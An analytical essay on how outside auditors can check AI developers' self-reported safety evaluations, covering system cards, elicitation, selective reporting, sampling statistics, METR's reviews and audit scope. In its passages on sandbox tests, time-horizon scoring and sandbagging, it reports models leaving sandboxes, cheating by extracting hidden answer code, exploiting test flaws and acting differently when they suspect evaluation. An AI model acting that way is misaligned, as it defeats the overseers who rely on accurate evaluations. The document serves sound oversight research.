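# Auditing AI developers' own safety evaluations, and where gaming moves when only part can be checked

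## Self-reported safety evaluations and what it means to check them

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities (such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network), bad behaviour (such as deceiving users) and weak spots in the safeguards against misuse. In a self-reported safety evaluation, the developer picks the test, runs it on its own model and publishes the result, usually in a long document called a system card. Outside organisations run some tests too, but most of what the public knows about a new model's safety comes from the company that wants to sell it.

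The obvious remedy is to have somebody else check the developer's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from several dozen researchers, argues that third parties are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. But checks take money and expert time. If an auditor has the resources to check only some of the claims, the developer still decides what to do about the unchecked ones.

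### From a test to a published sentence

Anthropic released its AI model Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In the system card, the company concluded, among other things, that the model does not reach a danger threshold called CB-2. A company has to do a lot of work before it can draw that conclusion.

A developer evaluating its own model has to define the threat. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September, CB-1 covers abilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers those relevant to making new ones. Anthropic writes these definitions itself, and their exact wording matters. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the company had narrowed the CB-2 description that spring. It had covered models that could significantly help threat actors, but now covered only models that could "functionally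 substitute for scarce human expertise". He considered this a strictly harder threshold to reach. Anthropic called the change a revision in its safety policy and a clarification in the system card.

Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the November card's description of the test. Teams of experts used the model to work on two scenarios, with 16 participants in each, and graders marked the teams' reports. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Neither is a weapon, so a reader has to accept them as stand-ins for the real danger.

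It also matters which version of a model is tested. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones and organisations must apply to use it. The teams in the exercise used Mythos. If they had used Fable, refusals might have hidden much of what the model can do.

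Elicitation is testers' term for the effort to bring out a model's full ability. Here it involved skilled people, working time and software tools. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic suggested came from particular products and tools, not necessarily from any limit in the model. If so, the scores understate what the same teams could have done with better software.

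No report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 is highly capable at literature review and computational analysis but poor at judging what is new and which technical details matter.

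The low feasibility scores support the conclusion that the model stays below CB-2, but the estimates of time saved count somewhat against it. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, an outsider who confirmed every score in the exercise still could not confirm the conclusion.

### Why outsiders cannot retrace the steps

A sceptical biologist who repeated the exercise on the public model, Fable, would mostly be testing an older model, Opus 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's filters block most biology research tasks and that Anthropic then serves an answer from Opus 5 instead.

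A responsible developer also could not post the working papers of such an exercise online, because a report good enough to worry the graders would itself be hazardous. Other tests lose their value once they are public. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI built it from 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet published. The secrecy keeps the answers out of the model's training data, but also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test.

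Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details are legitimately confidential. They complain that when companies withhold them, outsiders also can't learn the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models, from developers and outside testers, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one. Reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how they tested it, but only 0.35 on what access and resources the evaluators had and 0.15 on how they were selected and paid. The scores measure only how much a report discloses, not how good the tests were. The newest report in the sample dates from February 2025, so the averages may not hold for reports published in 2026.

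### The parts of a check

In the broad sense, an auditor is any outside party that checks a developer's claims, with or without access to non-public material. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" only for work with deep access, and they grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust.

A lot of outside testing does not check a developer's claims. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days before release and tested how far the model might speed up AI research. It stated that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic wrote in the model's card that external testing had produced findings "consistent with" its own determination on AI research, but findings can be consistent with a determination without verifying it.

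A dimension is one aspect of safety that can be tested separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, the model's ability to improve AI systems, and safeguards. Anthropic's dimensions include help with new weapons and respect for technical confinement. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested confinement by running more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping, and Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. An auditor who confirmed that figure would still not know whether the model helps with new weapons.

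Coverage is the share of dimensions, test runs or time periods that an audit can check. If a card makes one claim on each of ten dimensions and the developer opens its records on four of them, coverage by dimension is 40%.

Audit probability is the chance that the auditor checks a given claim. If the auditor has money for one check and picks one of the four open dimensions at random, each of those four claims has an audit probability of 25%. The developer knows that the other six claims have an audit probability of zero.

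Detection power is the chance that a check exposes a false claim, given that the auditor makes the check. Imagine that the developer holds 16 graded reports from an expert exercise and that one of them got a 3 where it deserved an 8. An auditor who regrades four reports, chosen at random and without mistakes, comes upon the bad one with a chance of 4 in 16, or 25%. The overall chance of exposure is the product of the two probabilities:

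audit probability × detection power = 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625

That is about one in sixteen. An auditor who only re-adds the developer's own marks has no chance of catching this falsehood, though they would catch an arithmetic error. The power to detect a falsehood therefore depends on both the check and the kind of falsehood, so a single figure for "how good the audit is" can mislead.

### Gaming, error and models that underperform

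Gaming means that a developer makes its model look safer to the checker without making it correspondingly safer. Developers can do this in different ways, which call for different checks.

Misreporting is stating a result that the evidence does not support. It is hard to prove, because proof usually requires records that outsiders lack, but the dispute over the Mythos 5.2 card illustrates what an accusation can look like. Anthropic decided that the model did not cross its threshold on the automation of AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz argued that this estimate meant Anthropic could not be confident in its conclusion. However, the estimate concerned a different internal model, though one of fairly similar ability by Mowshowitz's own account. Anthropic had also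 used a sustained doubling of pace as its yardstick in the Opus 5.5 card, which 1.9 does not quite reach. The dispute is about how to interpret uncertain evidence, and it falls far short of establishing that Anthropic reported something false.

Selective reporting is choosing which true results to produce or publish. Suppose, in an invented variant of the expert exercise, that the software keeps failing in the first round and no report scores above 3. The developer repairs the software and runs a second round, in which one report scores 6. If the developer publishes only the first round, every number in the card is correct but the reader is misled. Staufer and colleagues warn that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead when a company reports it selectively. An auditor who compares the published numbers with the underlying records will find that they match. To catch the omission,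 she needs a list of every round the developer ran.

Neglect is putting less safety work into dimensions that face fewer checks. The system card can still be accurate and complete, but the model is less safe in those dimensions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a result that outwardly resembles neglect. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, tested whether OpenAI's model would help a user get past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. OpenAI trains the model to refuse such requests and also uses separate classifiers to block dangerous ones. With the classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. With both protections on, the system refused every request, so a tester who saw only the finished product would have missed the drop.

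SecureBio reported preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. The model went on sale on 17 November. SecureBio does not say what caused the lapse. It may have been an accident of training in an unfinished version, and calling it neglect would require evidence about how OpenAI had divided its safety work.

Honest error can produce the same false statement as misreporting. Anthropic corrected a benchmark score in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 from 70.7% to 70.6%, a change too small to benefit anyone. A correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 mattered more. The card had said that one test had a limit of one million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, but the budget was unlimited. This changes how to interpret the result, since a model with no limit has more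 room to work. Anthropic published the correction within a week. A single error is poor evidence for or against intent, but a series of errors that all made the developer's models look safer would be much better evidence of it.

Finally, gaming by developers is different from underperformance by the model itself. A model may do worse on a test of dangerous abilities than it could, or behave better in a test than in use, because something in the situation indicates that it is being tested. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) treats sandbagging as a separate risk and lists among the report's limitations that awareness of evaluation "may be more prevalent than we believe".

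The sandbox result illustrates the difficulty. Mythos 5 had gone outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%, so 3.1% is a large drop. It could come partly from better conduct and partly from better recognition of tests. Help Net Security reports that the 5.2 models produced remarks suspecting an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A developer in this position may have recorded and published everything faithfully, and an auditor would find its files in order. It becomes gaming if the developer knows that a score is unreliable for this reason and publishes it without the warning.

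### The question

An audit game is a mathematical model from economics in which an auditor and an audited party each anticipate the other's likely response. Here, the auditor decides what to check, and the developer decides where and how much to game. An auditing game, despite the similar name, is a practical exercise in AI research in which one team deliberately trains a hidden flaw into a model and other teams try to find it. The exercise tests methods for examining models. It does not show how a company behaves when it expects an inspection, which is what audit games address.

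The question for those models, and for the evidence from other fields, is whether making one dimension easier to check reduces total gaming or shifts it to dimensions that nobody checks.

Let *g*₁ be the amount of gaming on a dimension that the auditor can check and *g*₂ the amount on one that nobody checks, both in the same unit, say points by which the model looks safer than it is. Start with *g*₁ = 6 and *g*₂ = 4, a total of 10. Checks on the first dimension become cheaper, the auditor makes more of them, and *g*₁ drops to 2. The outcome now depends on *g*₂:

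| *g*₂ after the change | Total gaming | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | Gaming has fallen and none has moved |
| 6 | 8 | Half of the reduction has moved |
| 8 | 10 | All of it has moved |
| 9 | 11 | Cheaper checks have made matters worse |

Displacement is the rise in *g*₂ that the extra checking causes. Total gaming falls only if that rise is smaller than the drop in *g*₁. Adding the two assumes that a point of gaming is equally harmful on either dimension, which is often untrue. If a point on the unchecked dimension does twice the harm, the break-even value of *g*₂ falls from 8 to 6, and a rise in *g*₂ half as large as the drop in *g*₁ cancels the whole benefit.

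## What an auditor must check to confirm a reported result

How much work a check takes depends on what the auditor has to establish. Suppose a developer writes in a system card that its new model helped with 2% of 1,000 requests for cyberattacks, and that its safeguards are therefore adequate. To confirm this, an auditor must check six claims, any of which can be false even if the other five are true.

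| Claim | Evidence that settles it | Access the auditor needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: the tested model is the released one | Matching fingerprints of the model files, settings and filters | Release records, or the files themselves | Low if the developer keeps good records |
| Procedure: the developer ran the test as described | Test code, exact prompts, time-stamped logs | Internal code and logs | Days of expert reading |
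| Elicitation: the testers tried hard enough to draw out the ability | Results with more computing, better tools and no refusals | A version without safeguards, and the developer's best tools | High, with no natural end |
| Completeness: no runs are missing | A list of all runs that agrees with the computing records | Records that the test team does not control | Moderate |
| Scoring: the marks are right | A second marking of the same answers | Full transcripts and the marking rules | Rises with the number and difficulty of the transcripts |
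| Conclusion: the result supports what the developer infers from it | A threshold fixed before the test, and the argument that leads from the score to the decision | Internal criteria and risk assessments | Little money, much judgement |

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the costs of outside assessments but gives no figures, so the last column is only a rough guide.

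### How each claim can fail

An auditor must check that the model tested is the one customers use, because developers keep changing a model until shortly before release. SecureBio tested two variants of OpenAI's model, and without the classifiers they behaved so differently that a correct score for one would have badly misdescribed the other. Auditors usually compare models using a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash of the tested model matches the hash of the model on the company's servers, the two are the same, and the auditor never has to see the model itself. But she has to trust that the second hash really came from the servers. She also needs to compare the settings and filters, because customers use the model with them in place.

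The auditor checks the procedure by comparing the published description with the code and the logs. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the chance to retry. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that a model may finish a long task in a harness that retries failed actions but never finish it in a simpler one. Two teams can therefore give the same model the same tasks and honestly report different scores.

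Elicitation is harder to check, because nobody can prove that the testers tried everything. OpenAI cites a test of hacking ability by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI concludes that such a score shows what a model did with a given harness and budget, not the most it can do. A developer that wants to report a low level of danger therefore has a reason to choose a small budget. An auditor can confirm the budget and show that a larger one gives a higher score, but she can't show that no better method exists.

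It is difficult to tell from a developer's files whether they include every run, since an omitted run leaves no visible gap. The auditor needs a separate source, such as the records of which jobs ran on the company's computers. Gaps can also be innocent, as in a case from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training environments (the simulated tasks on which it trains a model) for rewards that might encourage power-seeking. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic staff had reviewed the missing environments and found them no more worrying than the rest, which removed much of METR's doubt.

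Scores depend on the scoring rules as well as the marker's accuracy, so two markers can agree on everything a model did and still disagree on whether it passed.

The conclusion can fail even if the other five claims hold. Mowshowitz asked which score on the Mythos 5.2 card would have changed the decision, and the same question applies to other reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 with a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. None of the three developers stated concretely what would have falsified its conclusion, gave full details of elicitation, or provided an example question.

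### Reading the documents

The check that takes the least work is to read what the developer wrote and ask questions about it. The Frontier Model Forum counts this as part of confirmation, its term for assessments that examine the developer's own tests and reasoning. Confirmation includes two kinds of review. In a methodology review, the assessor asks whether a test measures what it should, such as whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to build a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. In a holistic review, the assessor follows the argument from the results to the decision and looks for weak steps, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

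The Forum acknowledges that both kinds of review have limits. A methodology review cannot catch mistakes that arise only when somebody runs the test. The documents in a holistic review describe how a safeguard should work, but the safeguard may work differently in practice. Of the six claims, reading works well for checking the conclusion and the design of the procedure, but poorly for checking identity and completeness.

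METR's several published reviews of this kind are the best available evidence on what an auditor can achieve by reading. Its review of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dealt mainly with elicitation. OpenAI planned to let anyone download this model, so attackers could retrain it to remove its refusals or increase its dangerous abilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers first retrained the model in these ways themselves to find out how dangerous it could become.

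METR (2025) reviewed the method. It received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an older model, o4-mini, that had undergone the same treatment. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned elicitation or further tests, bore on catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. OpenAI adopted nine of them according to its model card, but eight according to METR's tally.

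Some of the changes affected the result directly. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, which measures whether a model can spot errors in laboratory protocols. METR reasoned that ProtocolQA might therefore decide whether OpenAI classed a model as highly dangerous, so it asked for more checks of the test and for training data more like it. OpenAI fixed faults that had inflated scores on an earlier version of the test, reran all the models, and added protocols with planted errors to the training data.

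METR could help improve the measurement, but could not check the decision that OpenAI based on it. METR asked for clear criteria for classing a model as "High" capability, and OpenAI replied that it makes this decision through a holistic process. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said that it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, registered in advance, but did not share them or the reasons for them.

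METR had more time and more material for its first review of an Anthropic risk report, which ran from 20 August to late October 2025. In the report, Anthropic argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and sample data from Anthropic's tests. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that quietly lowered its measured abilities. Another was that METR's access let it draw out performance comparable to the best Anthropic had seen internally.

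METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to a similar list for GPT-5 increased its confidence in its own measurements. But such answers come from the company under review, so to test Anthropic's, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also relied on Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing, adjusted for better methods, had gone into one model than into another. It received details of the method but could not verify the figures.

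The checklist did lead to one important correction. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out, which makes the written reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic first answered that training pressure of this kind had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

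An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. The difference is not the number of issues Anthropic fixed, because some of those in the published version were new. METR had no power to search Anthropic's files, but it got the company to correct a material statement because Anthropic was willing to check. A company that wanted to mislead could have repeated its first answer, and METR would have had little chance of noticing.

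The reviews of the reports on Opus 4.6 show that a simple count can leave out how the answers were obtained. Anthropic based its view that the model could not automate AI research mainly on a survey of its staff. It wrote that none of 16 participants believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that three had at first called this likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that all of them then changed their answers. METR thought that being singled out might have put pressure on them, though it had no evidence of this.

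METR looked at the survey again in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). By then, Anthropic had told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR (2026) wrote in a summary that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

The wording of the survey mattered more than the miscount. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so fifteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as fifteen who put it at zero. METR also had only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not judge how the company had worded its questions.

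METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. An auditor can therefore agree with a developer's conclusion while finding that the reported evidence does not establish it, and a reader who sees only the agreement will overrate that evidence.

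Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden task without attracting attention, had flaws, and that the model probably performs worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Between 11 February and 4 March 2026, METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. It dropped two significant and six minor issues after Anthropic revised the report.

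### Marking the transcripts again

A transcript is the full record of what a model wrote and did during a test. An auditor with transcripts can mark the answers herself without running the model, which is the most direct way to check the scoring.

Marking a test a second time can change the result a lot, as happened with one of METR's own tests. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate dropped to about 6 hours.

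With GPT-5.6 Sol the choice of rule mattered even more. METR (2026) found that this model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
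| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, although both come from the same attempts. An auditor who confirmed that every attempt was marked correctly under one rule would still have to ask why the developer chose that rule, particularly if it makes the model look less capable and therefore safer.

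An auditor often doesn't need to mark every transcript again. Suppose the model failed on 50 of the 1,000 cyberattack requests, but the developer wrongly marked 30 of those failures as passes. The developer then reports a 2% failure rate instead of 5%, and 980 transcripts are marked as passes. If the auditor reads 92 of these at random and recognises any failure she sees, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 30. At five minutes a transcript, this takes less than eight hours.

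The auditor has to read more transcripts when failures are rarer. If the developer reports a failure rate of 0.2% and the true rate is 0.5%, only 3 of the 998 apparent passes are marked wrongly. To have the same 95% chance of finding at least one of them, she has to read 630 transcripts, which takes more than 50 hours. Finding one would give her a good reason to read the rest, but it would not prove that the true rate is 0.5%, since it might be the only wrong mark.

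An auditor can re-mark only the transcripts it receives. Re-marking is also expensive when the marker must be an expert, as with a plan for a biological experiment, or when a transcript covers many hours of the model's work.

### Running the test again

The Frontier Model Forum uses "replication" to mean repeating the developer's own test. Assessors sometimes rerun a whole set of tests, but more often they pick results that are surprising, critical to safety, or close to a threshold. Replication can expose errors in the original code or show that a small change in a prompt alters the result. Assessors need the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model, which the Forum says is often difficult to arrange. Some of the methods may also be too sensitive to share.

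A model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, so a second run will seldom give exactly the same score. The auditor has to decide how large a gap is too large for luck. Let *p*₀ be the failure rate that the developer reports and *p*₁ a higher rate that the auditor wants to be able to catch. She accepts a 5% chance of flagging a developer whose figure is correct, and she wants an 80% chance of flagging one whose true rate is *p*₁. That 80% is the detection power of her check against this particular falsehood. The standard approximation for the number of prompts is:

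*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a reported 2% and a true 5%:

*n* = [(0.2303 + 0.1834) / 0.03]² ≈ 190

For 0.2% and 0.5%, the same formula gives about 1,960. Both numbers are somewhat too low, because failures come in whole numbers and the normal curve ignores this. With 191 prompts, the auditor would have to wait for 8 failures before raising a flag, since 7 would accuse too many honest developers. Her real chance of catching a 5% rate would then be about 74%. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives the following:

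| Reported rate | True rate | Prompts, approximate | Prompts, exact | Flag the result at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 190 | 226 | 9 or more failures |
| 0.2% | 0.5% | 1,960 | 2,275 | 9 or more failures |

The auditor needs to see about the same number of failures in both rows, so when failures are ten times rarer, she has to run ten times as many prompts. To tell a rate of 0.002% from one of 0.005%, she needs about 228,000 prompts. Rare failures often matter most, because a popular model answers so many requests that even a tiny failure rate produces many harmful answers.

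These figures assume that every prompt is an independent trial. Test sets often contain many variants of one request, and a model that refuses one variant tends to refuse the others. If the prompts come in groups of ten and the correlation within a group is 0.2, the auditor needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many prompts, or 633 instead of 226.

The calculation also treats the developer's reported 2% as the exact failure rate, but 20 failures in 1,000 prompts are compatible with a true rate from about 1.3% to 3.1%. An honest developer whose model fails 3% of the time could have measured 2% by chance, and a fair auditor would allow for this before alleging anything.

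Running 2,275 prompts may be feasible for an automated test with short answers, but nobody could repeat Anthropic's expert exercise on that scale. One repetition would require another 32 qualified participants, and any difference in the scores could come from the participants rather than the model.

A replication that disagrees with the published figure does not show which of the developer's claims is wrong. The developer may have tested a different model version or used different settings from those it reported, left out a bad run, or graded too generously. To find out, the auditor has to check the logs and transcripts.

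### Testing by other methods

An auditor can also ignore the developer's test and design her own. The Frontier Model Forum calls this robustness assessment and divides it into open-ended assessment, in which outsiders choose their own methods for measuring a model's abilities and safety, and adversarial testing, in which they try to break the safeguards. (The Forum has a further category, supplementation, for outside experts who help the developer to build or run tests. They add skill, but they are not checking a claim.)

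Open-ended assessment and adversarial testing require different access from replication. For an open-ended assessment, a representative version of the model and the existing documents may be enough, though a version with less safety training can help. Adversarial testers need the safeguards switched on, because they are testing the safeguards. The Forum adds that both take a lot of time, and that few people have both skill in elicitation and deep knowledge of a field such as biology.

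In one such test, as OpenAI describes it, experts at the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single pattern of attack that got harmful cyber content out of the model across all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built a harness that applied the pattern automatically at every turn. A success like this can refute a claim that safeguards withstand experts, whatever the developer's own score was. A failed attempt would have been weaker evidence, because a more skilled team or one with more time might have succeeded.

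An auditor can also use other kinds of tests to check whether a reassuring score should be trusted. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 in a situation where it could infer that a high score might lead to the removal of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is evidence against deliberate underperformance. However, Apollo also read the model's raw reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of the samples that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in a control condition. Apollo could not have seen these signs from the scores alone.

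Independent testers often still have to rely on what the developer tells them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without guardrails, access to the raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. When its own measurement turned out to be unreliable, METR judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on self-reported benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

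### AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can both confirm a developer's reported result but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express the difference.

The authors judge that AAL-1 corresponds to the peak of current practice as of January 2026, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. At the lower levels, auditors rely more heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system.

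AAL-2 requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and look more broadly at risks across the company. The authors consider it a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.

At AAL-3, auditors take even fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, internal processes and risks. The authors consider this level not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

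At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. This level isn't feasible yet either, and the authors want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research and pilots that could make it feasible.

METR's reviews look much closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-4 on this scale. METR read confidential documents and asked searching questions, but it depended on Anthropic's answers and could rarely test them against independent records. Such a review is a serious check on reasoning and honest error, but it does not prove that the company withheld nothing.

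For higher levels, Brundage and colleagues envision access to staff, governance records, training processes and the allocation of computing power. Seeing how computing power was allocated would help auditors check completeness, because a hidden test run uses computing time that somebody has to account for. They also propose that audit findings lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If a developer updates the model a week after the audit, the identity claim fails for the new version, and the old finding should not carry over without a fresh check.

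### Attested and cryptographic evaluation

Technical proof could in principle replace some of the trust in the developer. One approach uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner cannot easily read or alter. The developer loads the model, the test and the scoring program into it. The chip computes a hash of everything loaded, runs the test, and signs the hash and the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider can verify the signature with the matching public key. This process, called attestation, lets her confirm which files produced the score without seeing the model.

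A zero-knowledge proof can do a similar job using mathematics instead of special hardware. The developer publishes a hash of the model, then a proof that a model with this hash produces these outputs from these inputs. The proof does not reveal the model, but generating the proof takes far more computing than running the test, which is a serious obstacle with very large models.

Either method can settle the procedure claim to the extent that the procedure consists of running a program. To settle the identity claim, the auditor also needs the same kind of evidence from the service that customers use. Without it, she knows only which model the developer tested. With attestation, she also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a way around the protection.

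A signature can show that a particular scoring program ran, but not that the program scored the answers correctly, so someone still has to read transcripts to check for harmful answers marked as harmless. The signed record can also include the budget and tools used for elicitation. This rules out a false description of the effort, but doesn't show that the effort was enough. Whether the score supports the developer's conclusion still has to be argued.

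Whether a developer has reported every run is hard to check, because an attested record covers only the runs inside the protected environment. The signatures would all be valid even if the developer had run the same test fifty times on other machines, picked the settings that gave the best result, and then made one attested run. To close this gap, the auditor would need reliable records from every machine on which the developer could have run the test, or an agreement, made before any testing began, on which run would count.

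## Who sets the scope of an audit and who pays for it

When an audit covers only some of a developer's claims, the choice of which claims to cover can matter more than how carefully the auditor works. The developer usually knows better than anyone where its evidence is weak, so if it sets the scope, it can leave out the claims that depend on that evidence.

Suppose a system card makes ten claims and one of them is false. A meticulous auditor checks four claims and never misses a falsehood. A hurried auditor checks all ten but has only a 50% chance of catching the false one. If the meticulous auditor's four claims are picked at random, her chance is 40%. If the developer knows which claim is false and picks four others, her chance drops to zero, however skilled or well staffed she is. The hurried auditor's chance is still 50%, because she checks every claim.

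A 2021 New York City law requires employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the law's scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Employers largely judge for themselves whether their software falls under the law. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers. Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers had no such tool or decided that theirs did not count.

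### Contracts before a release

Outside evaluators have mostly worked under contracts negotiated with the developer before a model's release. The developer chooses the evaluator, the two sides agree on what to test, and the developer supplies the model when it is ready. The developer therefore knows the scope in advance and risks only bad publicity if it refuses a test.

The developer also controls how much time evaluators get. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to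 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be.

Contracts can also cover publication. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post. METR could still report the model's frequent cheating, but readers can't know whether the approval process removed other awkward findings.

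### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months instead of testing a finished model from outside. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed using embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026 as part of a plan to slow AI development in a way that outsiders could verify. Under the terms Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), evaluators would get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

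Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest. Anthropic later made a similar agreement with METR. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architecture.

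Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

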